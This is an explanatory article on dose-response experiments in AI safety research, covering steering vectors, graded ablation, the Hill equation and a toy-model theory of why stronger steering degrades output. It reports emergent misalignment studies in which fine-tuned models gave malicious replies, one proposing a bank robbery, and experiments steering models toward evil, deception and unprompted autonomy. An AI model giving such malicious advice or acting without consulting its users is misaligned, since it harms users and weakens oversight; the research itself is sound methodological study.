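# Dose-response experiments and graded ablations in AI safety research

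## What is a dose-response experiment?

A dose-response experiment applies one intervention at several strengths and records the outcome at each. Pharmacologists and toxicologists have used this design for more than a century. AI safety researchers now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, where the intervention may alter a model's internal computation, its training data or its size. A simpler experiment compares a single strength with no intervention, which is often good enough but can be badly misleading.

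Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to make a language model more autonomous, meaning more likely to act without asking the user for help. Yap used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state while it runs. A multiplier called the steering coefficient (α) sets the strength of the steering. The model worked through 50 simulated tasks at each strength, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user questions.

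Suppose the experiment had stopped at α = 5. Without steering, the model made about one request for help per task. At α = 5 it made none in any of the 50. One of the paper's measures counts a run as autonomous if it contains no request for help, and on that measure α = 5 earns a perfect score. Here are all six strengths:

| α | Requests for help per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
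|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At α = 5, requests for help disappeared because all the other tool calls did too. The real gain in independent action came at α = 2 and 3. Testing only α = 1 would have misled in the other direction, since requests for help rose slightly there (a difference that size would occur by chance about one time in five). Counting the other tool calls would have revealed the collapse at α = 5 without testing a second strength, but it would not have shown that the vector works at α = 2.

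### The curve and its formula

The dose is the amount of the intervention. The response is whatever the experimenter measures, such as blood pressure or the share of a model's answers that are harmful. Plotting one against the other gives a dose-response curve, and the usual formula for such a curve is the Hill equation:

E = E0 + Emax · D^n / (EC50^n + D^n)

D is the dose and E is the response. E0 is the baseline, the response at dose zero. Emax is the maximum effect, the largest change from baseline that the intervention can produce, so the curve levels off at E0 + Emax. EC50 is the half-maximal dose, which produces half of Emax. The exponent n sets how steep the curve is.

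Take a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time when left alone (E0 = 10), an intervention that can add at most 80 percentage points (Emax = 80), and a half-maximal dose of 4. At dose 2 with n = 1, the fraction is 2/(4 + 2), or one third. A third of 80 is 26.7, and the baseline brings the total to 36.7%. With n = 4 the fraction is 16/(256 + 16), about 0.06, and the total is only 14.7%. The same arithmetic at other doses gives two very different curves:

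| Dose | Harmful answers, n = 1 | Harmful answers, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 89.7% |

Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1, but only a threefold increase when n = 4. The n = 4 curve looks like a switch, but under the formula every dose above zero has some effect. Dose 1 raises the rate from 10.0% to 10.3%, though an experimenter would need roughly 150,000 answers at each of the two doses to detect the difference reliably. "Threshold" can mean either a dose below which there is no effect or a dose below which the effect is too small to detect, and it matters which one a claim is about.

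Testing a single dose also cannot separate potency (a low EC50) from efficacy (a high Emax). Suppose a second intervention, also with n = 1, has half the maximum effect (Emax = 40) and a quarter of the half-maximal dose (EC50 = 1). Both interventions produce 36.7% harmful answers at dose 2, but at dose 16 the first produces 74% and the second about 48%. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in language models and estimates how far a steering curve shifts between two deployment contexts.

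The Hill equation describes two of the three basic curve shapes. The first is a monotonic response, which only rises or only falls as the dose grows. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who is not the Hill of the equation, counted such a gradient among the signs of a causal link. The second is a threshold, which the n = 4 column approximates. The third is an inverted U, in which the response climbs to a peak and then falls. The equation cannot produce this shape because its fraction never turns back down. The curve in the autonomy experiment rises and then falls in this way. The write-up calls it a smooth inverted U, although the drop between α = 3 and α = 5 looks abrupt.

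An inverted U can also come from the design of the study. The standard regulatory text on these experiments, the international guideline *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (US Food and Drug Administration, 1994), describes trials in which doctors keep raising the dose until a patient responds. The patients who end up on the highest dose are the ones the drug helps least, so a crude plot shows high doses doing worse than moderate ones even if no patient got worse at a higher dose.

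### Applied dose and delivered dose

Two people each swallow a 200 mg tablet. One weighs 50 kg and the other 100 kg, so the first has taken 4 mg per kilogram of body weight and the second 2 mg. Even if both took the same dose per kilogram, the drug's concentration in their blood could differ, because bodies absorb and clear drugs at different rates. The drug also has to get from the blood to the organ where it acts.

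Toxicologists distinguish between applied and delivered doses. *Exposure Calculations*, a reference page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines the applied dose as the amount at an absorption barrier such as the skin or gut wall, and the delivered dose as the amount that reaches the place where the harm occurs. The difference can be large even in a dish. *The interaction of AB-680, a CD73 inhibitor, with NBTI*, a study of heart muscle, describes how living tissue breaks down the signalling molecule adenosine so fast that its concentration in the surrounding bath can differ significantly from its concentration at the receptors.

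The meaning of a dose-response curve depends on how the dose is measured. If responses look erratic when plotted against milligrams swallowed but orderly when plotted against blood concentration, the drug may be acting consistently on people who absorbed or cleared it differently. The FDA guideline suggests replotting data from old trials against blood concentration, but warns that a third factor, such as kidney disease, may alter both the blood level and the response.

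### The usable range and the placebo

Most interventions have at least two dose-response curves, one for the intended effect and one for the damage. The usable doses are those that produce the intended effect without much damage, a range pharmacologists call the therapeutic window.

The width of the usable range depends on how steep the curves are as well as how far apart they are. Suppose the wanted effect follows the n = 4 curve above, half-maximal at dose 4, and the damage follows an equally steep curve, half-maximal at dose 12. Someone who wants at least 80% of the maximum effect and will tolerate at most 10% of the maximum damage has to stay between doses 5.7 and 6.9. If both curves are gentle instead (n = 1), with the same half-maximal doses, reaching 80% of the effect takes a dose of 16, but the damage reaches 10% at dose 1.3, so no dose meets both requirements.

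According to the FDA guideline, drug companies have often first sold drugs at doses well onto the plateau of the dose-response curve, where a higher dose adds side effects but little benefit. Thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure depleted patients' potassium at these doses. The AIDS drug zidovudine (AZT) also went on sale at a high dose, and later studies found lower doses as effective and far better tolerated. The guideline defends the decision on AZT because patients urgently needed a first treatment, but otherwise discourages selling a drug at a high dose before studying lower ones.

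Researchers who steer language models define the range similarly. *Persona Dosing* (2026) reports how strongly a method can make a model express a trait while the mean coherence score of the model's text stays at 75 or above. Within that limit, a standard steering method called contrastive activation addition scored 92.7 for optimism but only 4.7 for evil on one of Meta's open Llama models, so its usable range depended heavily on the trait.

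A placebo is a treatment that resembles the real one but lacks its active ingredient. A rising curve is evidence of an effect even without a placebo group, according to the FDA guideline, but measuring the effect's absolute size usually requires one. A placebo group can also reveal an effect when the doses are badly chosen. If a trial had tested only doses 8 and 16 of the n = 4 curve, it would have found nearly equal responses of 85.3% and 89.7%, and only the comparison with the 10% response on placebo would show that the drug did anything. Comparing a single dose with placebo can show that a drug works, but it "cannot define the dose-response relationship". Under the guideline, a trial should include at least two doses besides placebo, and preferably more.

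In a drug trial, the placebo also serves as dose zero, but experiments on models use a separate control for each. Dose zero is the untouched model, and the placebo control is a dummy intervention of matching size, most often a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. The placebo control matters because almost any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), therefore plots its steering curves against ten random vectors. On a Gemma model, one of Google's open models, the curve for the sycophancy-reducing vectors is already outside the range of the random vectors at a coefficient of 1,000 and is furthest from it at 2,000.

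In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three internal directions of a small model together. In 7 of 72 outputs, the model's recipes or repair instructions turned into empty templates full of meaningless codes. Random vectors that distorted the model's internal state by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 outputs, so the size of the disturbance cannot be the whole explanation. But the random vectors were not an inert control, because they cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

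### Origins

*The quantitative analysis of drug-receptor interactions* (Colquhoun, 2006) dates quantitative pharmacology to 1909, when the physiologist A. V. Hill derived the n = 1 form of the curve while studying nicotine and curare. Hill published the general equation in January 1910, in work on how haemoglobin takes up oxygen. *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology* (Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues) describes this equation as the first quantitative receptor model in pharmacology. It also calls the model empirical, so a good fit does not by itself reveal the underlying mechanism.

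Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word... A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*, credits the pharmacologist A. J. Clark with observing that the n = 1 curve takes on the familiar S shape when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and is nearly straight between 20% and 80% of the maximum effect. This is one reason experimenters tend to space doses by factors of two or ten instead of in equal steps.

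Toxicologists draw the same curve with harm on the vertical axis, and they still dispute what happens at very low doses. Brain researchers such as Karl Lashley, who studied rats, similarly asked how much ability an animal loses as it loses more brain tissue.

### Machine-learning terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw involves chance, the same question can get different answers, so experimenters usually report a rate or an average over many samples. The autonomy experiment used only fifty tasks per strength. Independent tool calls rose by 1.01 standard deviations at α = 2, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43, and by 1.04 at α = 3,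 so we can't tell from these data which of the two strengths is the true peak.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns input into output. Modern language models process text in a stack of layers. For each token, they keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model in the opening example has 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 40 layers, and a residual stream with 2,048 entries per token. Steering adds α times the steering vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

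Researchers often compute the steering vector by subtraction. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts that encourage a behaviour and five that discourage it or are neutral, and paired each kind of prompt with 20 questions. They ran the pairs through an 8-billion-parameter model and recorded the activations at layer 15. They then subtracted the average activation under the other prompts from the average under the encouraging prompts to get the steering vector.

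The coefficient α is an applied dose. The delivered dose depends, among other things, on how large the activations already were. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the residual stream at one layer and got about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 is less than 1% of that length in the first model and almost 30% in the second. The delivered dose also depends on timing. When Yap applied the autonomy vector at α = 2 only while the model was writing, the model made 0.32 independent tool calls per task, compared with 0.30 without steering and 2.10 when the vector was also applied while the model processed the prompt. The paper's explanation is that the model finishes the computation that decides between asking and acting before it writes the first word, in which case the vector was applied at full strength but too late to affect that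 decision.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A number called the random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. If a point on a curve comes from only one seed, it is therefore a single observation, however many answers the experimenter samples from that model. Ablation means removing a component of a model, for example by setting its output to zero. In graded ablation, the experimenter removes a proportion λ of the component, where λ ranges from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully removed).

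Another language model, called the judge, usually then scores the thousands of answers. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance. They treated the judge's refusals and replies without a clear number as missing data. This rule is sensible, but it could distort the dose-response curve if the strongest doses produce the answers that are hardest to score.

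Much of the research on training data concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, and the resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. As a placebo control, they also fine-tuned on secure code and on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither produced the effect.

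Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, money and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o they had trained on wrong answers about car maintenance proposed robbing a bank. They trained three models per dataset, each with a different random seed, and had a GPT-4o judge score the answers to 44 prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This standard is stricter than the one Betley and colleagues used, so the two papers' percentages can't be compared directly.

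### The four doses

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, mostly vary four quantities. One of these, the steering coefficient, is the most like a drug dose because the experimenter can set it to any value and return it to zero afterwards.

The mixing fraction is the share of incorrect or misaligned examples in a fine-tuning dataset. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless data in several proportions and found that misaligned answers became more common as the insecure share grew, but only when the test prompt mentioned coding. Under the standard evaluation, the models appeared aligned at every proportion. Whether an experiment shows a dose-response relationship can therefore depend on which response it measures.

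The third quantity is λ, the degree of ablation. Researchers still ablate components by degrees less often than they remove them outright, but *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a related design that scales an internal change from 0 (the untouched model) to 1 (the nominal dose) and also reverses its sign.

Model size is the fourth, and researchers treat length of training in a similar way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests a capacity threshold. But researchers can't vary the size of a single model as they can vary α. Each point on a size curve is a different model with its own training history, so the comparison is more like giving a drug to different species than giving one patient several doses.

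## Why does a stronger steering vector not simply give more of the behaviour?

Doubling the steering coefficient α doubles the vector added to the model's activations, but it doesn't necessarily double the behaviour, because the model turns those activations into probabilities that must sum to one. If steering makes one word more likely, other words must lose probability, and at high strengths these can include words that express the target behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this mathematically in a simplified language model. In that model, the target concept as a whole keeps gaining probability as α grows, but most of the individual words that express it gain for a while and then lose. The model's general accuracy starts to fall as soon as α rises above zero.

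### Building and adding the vector

Most steering experiments use the subtraction that Bas and Novak used, which goes by the name difference of means. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established method. If μ₊ is the average activation over texts that show the target concept and μ₋ the average over texts that do not, the steering vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). To steer the model, the software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer:

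h ← h + αv

With α = 2, an activation of (0, 5) becomes (4, 3). A negative α pushes away from the concept.

The recipe leaves several choices open. The texts without the concept may express its opposite or be random. The experimenter may record only the activation at the last token of each prompt, as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) does, or average over all tokens in a text, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do.

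The most important choice for a dose-response curve is whether to rescale v. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* rescales every vector to length 1, so α alone sets the size of the push. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets the length of the push to a chosen multiple of the average activation length. If v has length 8 and the average activation has length 100, a coefficient of 2 gives a push of length 16 with the raw vector, 2 with the vector rescaled to length 1, and 200 with the push scaled to the average activation. Comparing coefficients across papers is therefore meaningless unless they are converted to a common unit.

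The delivered dose can vary even within one experiment. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the typical length of an activation depends strongly on its position in the prompt, but much less on its position in the generated text. The same αv is therefore larger relative to the activation at some prompt tokens than at others.

### The simplified model

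The theory uses an unconstrained features model, which stores one vector h for each context in its training data (a context is the text before the next token). The model multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training can set the stored vectors to any values, whereas a real model has to compute them from the text and has further layers between the point of steering and the output.

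Taimeskhanov and colleagues add two assumptions. In the first, concepts are non-overlapping groups of tokens, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and every token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from any other group. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

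The other assumption is perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. The toy model came close to this, reaching a loss of about 1.3318 on a small artificial dataset where the lowest possible loss was about 1.3317. Applying the assumption to real models is a much bigger leap, which the paper defends by arguing that they memorise much of their training data.

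### Why a token's probability rises and then falls

The key quantity is M(z), which the paper calls the log-odds of token z. It is the average log-probability of z over the concept contexts used to build the steering vector, minus its average log-probability over the non-concept contexts. A token with probability 0.10 after every concept context and 0.02 after every other context has M = ln(0.10/0.02) ≈ 1.6. Under the paper's assumptions, M is positive for tokens that belong to the concept and zero or negative for all others.

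Because training is perfect, a token's score in a given context equals the logarithm of its probability there, plus a constant that is the same for every token and that softmax cancels. The scores are W times the activation. Multiplying W by the steering vector therefore gives the average score over the concept contexts minus the average score over the others, and for token z that difference is M(z), again up to a constant. So adding αv to the activation adds α·M(z) to the score of token z. After exponentiating, the steered probability is

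p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(α·M(z′))

where p(z) is the unsteered probability in the current context and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For a concept token the top of this fraction always grows with α, but so, eventually, does the bottom. Differentiating shows which grows faster:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄(α))

M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current steered probabilities. A token's probability rises while its M is above this average and falls once its M is below it. The average increases with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with high M. Its rate of increase is the variance of M, which is positive unless every token has the same M. At large enough α, the average exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M in the vocabulary.

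### Three words

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards joy, and the next word has to be "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic". Their unsteered probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their values of M are −1, 1 and 2. At α = 1 the three weights are 0.70·e⁻¹ = 0.258, 0.25·e = 0.680 and 0.05·e² = 0.369. They add up to 1.307, so the probability of "happy" is 0.680/1.307, or 0.52. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

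| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.54 |
| 4 | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.92 | over 0.999 | 1.92 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at α ≈ 1.1, where the average M passes 1, and falls back to its starting value of 0.25 by α ≈ 2.7. An experimenter who counted only "happy" would find an inverted U and might conclude that strong steering makes the model less joyful, even though the combined probability of the two joyful words keeps rising with α.

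Words outside the concept can also become more likely at first. If the vocabulary also held a rare word with M = 0, its probability would initially rise because the average M starts below that, at −0.35. It would peak near α = 0.3. The paper proves that every token outside the concept peaks before every token inside it. At moderate α, the probabilities of unrelated words are already falling while those of most of the concept's words are still rising.

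The position of the peak depends on the prompt. Suppose the three words start at probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 on a second prompt. The values of M stay the same because they depend only on the texts used to build the vector, but "happy" now peaks at α ≈ 0.37. Steering at α = 1 lowers the probability of "happy" from 0.50 to 0.46 on this prompt, whereas it more than doubled that probability on the first.

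### The whole concept and the general damage

If F is the combined probability of all the concept's tokens, then

dF/dα = F·(1 − F)·(μ_in − μ_out)

where μ_in is the average M among the concept's tokens and μ_out the average among the rest. Concept tokens have a positive M and other tokens do not, so the last bracket is always positive and F always rises. If the bracket stayed constant, F would follow an exact sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle. In the example it drifts from 2.2 at α = 0 to 2.9 at α = 4, which bends the S slightly.

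A steering result can be poor even when the concept reaches 99.9%. At α = 4, the steered model answers "ecstatic" nine times in ten, whatever kind of joy fits the prompt.

To measure general damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For small α they find that cross-entropy rises by

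½·α²·(variance of M)

with the variance taken under the unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. In the joy example the variance is about 1.03. Cross-entropy on that prompt goes up by only 0.005 at α = 0.1 and by 0.022, roughly four times as much, at α = 0.2. By α = 1 the increase is 0.62, and by α = 4 it is 6.5. A little steering is therefore very cheap, and the price per unit of α climbs quickly.

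The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This follows from its assumption that the model is perfectly trained and so already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, which any change can only raise. A real model has not reached that minimum, so a small change in the right direction could lower its cross-entropy slightly. A model that gets worse at predicting ordinary text may also still do better on a particular task. Yap's model used its tools more independently at α = 2 than without steering.

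### What happens when α is very large

In the toy model, cross-entropy grows without limit as α increases. In a real transformer (the design behind today's language models), it levels off because of normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream activation to a standard size before each later layer uses it, and again before computing the final scores, preserving only its direction.

For example, two prompts might have the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), with a steering vector of (1, 0). Without steering, rescaling the activations to length 1 gives (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.80, 0.60), which point in quite different directions. Steering with α = 100 changes the original activations to (103, 4) and (96, 3). After rescaling, both are within 0.04 of (1, 0), so the model has almost lost the information about which prompt it received.

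The later layers also add to the residual stream. Their inputs are normalised, so what they add stays bounded however large α gets, and αv eventually far exceeds it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the final scores approach LN(v)·Wᵀ, where LN is the normalisation step and Wᵀ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. (For very negative α, the limit is the same with −v.) This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so beyond some strength the model produces nearly the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and raising α further changes little.

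### Tests on eleven models

The paper checks these predictions on eleven models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models range from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B with 8 billion, all small by current standards. The twelve concepts are apathy, depression, evil, humour, impoliteness, joy, lying, optimism, mathematics, coding, medicine and sycophancy. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. In the main experiments, the negative set was 500 texts that the model under test produced from an empty prompt, and steering added the same vector at every position of the input.

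The probabilities of single tokens rose and then fell across models and concepts, and the paper calls this evidence "unequivocal". The plots track the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200. Most of these peaked at an intermediate strength, while a few rose throughout. This is good evidence that the rise and fall is real, but because the tokens were chosen for being likely at α = 200, we can learn little from them about the many thousands of others.

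The theory is also less accurate at predicting which tokens become most likely under strong steering. In the toy model, these are the tokens with the highest M. In the real models, this generally held only for steering at the final layer. Steering at a middle layer usually favoured other tokens, though they still tended to fit the concept. At α = 200, the evil vector favoured words such as "murderous" and "deadly", and the medicine vector favoured words such as "cardiovascular" and "clinical".

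The cross-entropy predictions were more accurate. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in a U shape on either side of α = 0 and flattened at large α in every model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as the evil vector got stronger.

The evidence for the sigmoid prediction was the most mixed. To measure how often a concept appeared, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most curves looked like a sigmoid, but in the appendix they describe the prediction as only "partially verified (more often true than false)". Steering an early layer gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and a difficult concept like lying gave messier curves than joy. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely next token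 over a range of α, and the answers degenerated.

Judging errors partly explain one mismatch with the theory. In the paper's experiment steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. The judge had wrongly counted words like "cold" and "sad" in the early answers as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of gloomy text that should not count, removed much of the early spike. The diagnosis is convincing, but because the prompt was written to fix a known mismatch, the new result supports the theory less than a match on the first attempt would have.

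The original judging prompt also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A model that has collapsed into repeating "murderous" therefore gets full marks for evil, so the curve can stay high well past the strength at which the answers become useless. If the judge also required a sensible answer, the same outputs could produce an inverted U, which several studies of character traits have found.

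Sampling can also hide rare effects at low steering strengths. With only 384 answers per strength, a concept that turns up in one answer per thousand would most likely be missing from the sample, so a curve may start flat only because the effect is too rare to detect.

### What the toy model leaves out

Real text mixes concepts, and an abstract concept such as deception has no fixed list of words. "Sure" can open a kind answer or a dangerous one. The paper acknowledges both points and lists mixed contexts as future work. Its proofs do not need all of its assumptions. The formula for steered probabilities assumes only perfect training, so it does not depend on how concepts divide up the vocabulary. The results about concepts hold as long as the concept's tokens have a positive M and the others do not.

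A more basic gap is that the theory covers only one token at a time. A real answer is a long sequence in which each token changes the context for the next, and an action such as calling a search tool requires many tokens in the right order. The theory does not predict how often a steered model will complete such a sequence, which is what most safety experiments measure.

### Two other accounts of the curve

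Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the sigmoid differently in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and propose that each unit of steering strength adds a constant to the log-odds of that belief. If a model starts with a 1% chance of answering as the persona would, and each unit adds 2 to the log-odds, the chance rises to 7%, 36% and then 80% over the first three units. Each unit changes the log-odds by the same amount, but most of the increase in probability comes from the second and third.

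They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Their formula also includes the number of example answers in the prompt. These examples add to the log-odds too, so a model steered towards a persona can need fewer of them to adopt it. For steering strengths that were not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

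This result is strong over the range it covers, but Bigelow and colleagues limited their main analysis to strengths at which the response was monotonic, and they report that the pattern breaks down when the vector gets too large. The bump in the joy example also could not appear in a yes-or-no format, because it needs at least three competing tokens.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Steering Works* that the decline at high strength comes from activations leaving the limited region where training clustered them, rather than from competition between words. In their account, the later layers can process only activations in or near that region. Mild steering moves an activation along the concept direction within the region, while strong steering pushes it out and makes the output incoherent.

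For two models, they compared the probabilities of paired answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. As steering increased, the log-odds between the two answers, which they call preference, rose linearly at first, then bent and flattened. A second measure, utility, depends on the pair's combined probability and is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task. It was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Formulas based on their account fitted the curves with R² above 0.95 in most settings.

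The fits do not show that activations leaving their usual region cause the decline. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so it can fit many shapes. The toy model also predicts much the same measurements without any such region. If the paired answers were "happy" and "fine" in the joy example, their log-odds would rise in a straight line, by 2 per unit of α. Their combined probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.72, 0.42 and 0.08 at the four strengths in the table, only because "ecstatic" takes their place. Normalisation would account for the flattening. Xu and colleagues may still be right about real models, where both effects could occur at once, but their utility measure does not distinguish a broken model from one that now gives more probability to a different word.

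### Choosing α

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The experimenter first finds α*, the largest α before the model clearly degenerates, for example before a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. The experimenter then searches between 0 and α* for the strength that produces the most of the concept while keeping quality loss within a fixed limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

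In the joy example, limiting the rise in cross-entropy to 1 gives α ≈ 1.28, where the two joyful words together have a probability of 0.89. Because the concept's total probability always rises with α in the toy model, the second step always selects the largest α within the limit. The experimenter therefore has to decide how much damage to accept, and the theory provides no way to choose. In a real model, the measured concept curve may dip as α increases, so the search is still worth doing.

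The paper suggests the rule in its conclusion but does not test it. *Towards understanding steering strength* (Garreau, 2026), a talk on the same results, lists an "actionable choice of α" as future work.

A single α for all prompts may also be the wrong target, because the peak can move far from one prompt to the next. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two existing methods that adjust the strength as they go. Adaptive Activation Steering uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, and steers harder when the probe's score is low. At each step, Dynamic Activation Composition compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a trial push, and steers only weakly if the push makes little difference. With either method, the number the experimenter sets is no longer the dose that each token receives, so a dose-response curve needs a record of the strength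 the method applied.

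## What do measured steering curves look like?

Researchers who steered at high coefficients have mostly found that the behaviour rises and then falls as the coefficient increases, while those who used only low coefficients have found a nearly linear relationship. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments covered different ranges and measured different things.

### Fifty behaviours on one model

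Bas and Novak tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included formatting habits such as double spacing, personas such as a pirate, personality traits, misaligned tendencies such as deception, and impersonations of figures like Marie Curie. The average trait score rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at the largest coefficients. For a minority of behaviours, mostly format and style, the trait score kept rising with stronger steering, perhaps because features like double spacing can persist in incoherent text.

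The top of this range is extreme. Bas and Novak's description suggests that they left their vectors at their raw length. If so, α = 1 already moves an activation by the full average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and α = 20 moves it twenty times as far. The gradual decline could also come partly from averaging. If each behaviour held steady and then collapsed at a different coefficient, the average would still decline smoothly.

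The ranking of the categories is less certain than the shape of the curves. In the sweep, personas and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. But in Bas and Novak's comparison of steering with prompting, steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits and only 67.1 on personas. Both results can be true only if the two analyses used different coefficients or weighted them differently. The comparison also includes many damaged answers, since steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and prompted text about 88.

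The position of the peak depends on how well the experimenter has estimated the vector. When Bas and Novak built vectors from few examples, performance peaked at low coefficients. With more examples, performance kept improving up to higher coefficients. One likely reason is that a noisy vector pushes partly in the wrong direction. Suppose a vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the ideal direction (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular). It pushes 9 units along that direction and 4.4 units perpendicular to it, and doubling α doubles both. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most of 36 behaviours, 100 examples were enough to build a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one built from 500.

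### Three curve types from a few doses

Yap steered the same 35-billion-parameter model along four other traits besides autonomy. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Yap sorts the results into three types of curve:

| Trait | What happened as α rose | Yap's label |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independent tool calls peaked at α = 2 to 3 and vanished by α = 5 | Inverted U |
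| Deference (steering the prompt only) | Independent tool calls rose by 0.23 standard deviations at α = 1 and 0.80 at α = 2; at α = 3, 84% of tasks had no tool call | Inverted U |
| Eagerness to use tools | 58% of tasks had no tool call at α = 2, but only 26% at α = 3 | Phase transition |
| Persistence, risk calibration | Requests for help fell and nothing replaced them | Pure suppression |

Steering towards deference made the model act more independently, the opposite of what the name suggests. Yap defined deference partly as taking instructions literally, and a model that does this may carry out the task without asking questions. Yap's own explanation is that all five vectors mostly change the same underlying tendency to either act or ask.

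Outside the autonomy sweep, the curve shapes are based mainly on three doses (α = 1, 2 and 3), which is very few for telling curve types apart. The "phase transition" depends on a dip in tool use at α = 2, where 58% of tasks had no tool call, compared with 38% without steering. With 50 tasks per condition, a difference that size would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and Yap ran 35 steered conditions. The recovery at α = 3 was also uneven across tasks. Tool calls rose from 1.34 per task to 4.26, mostly web searches, but the standardised effect on independent calls was only 0.39. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation above 10 among the steered tasks, so a few tasks with dozens of searches probably account for much of the rise.

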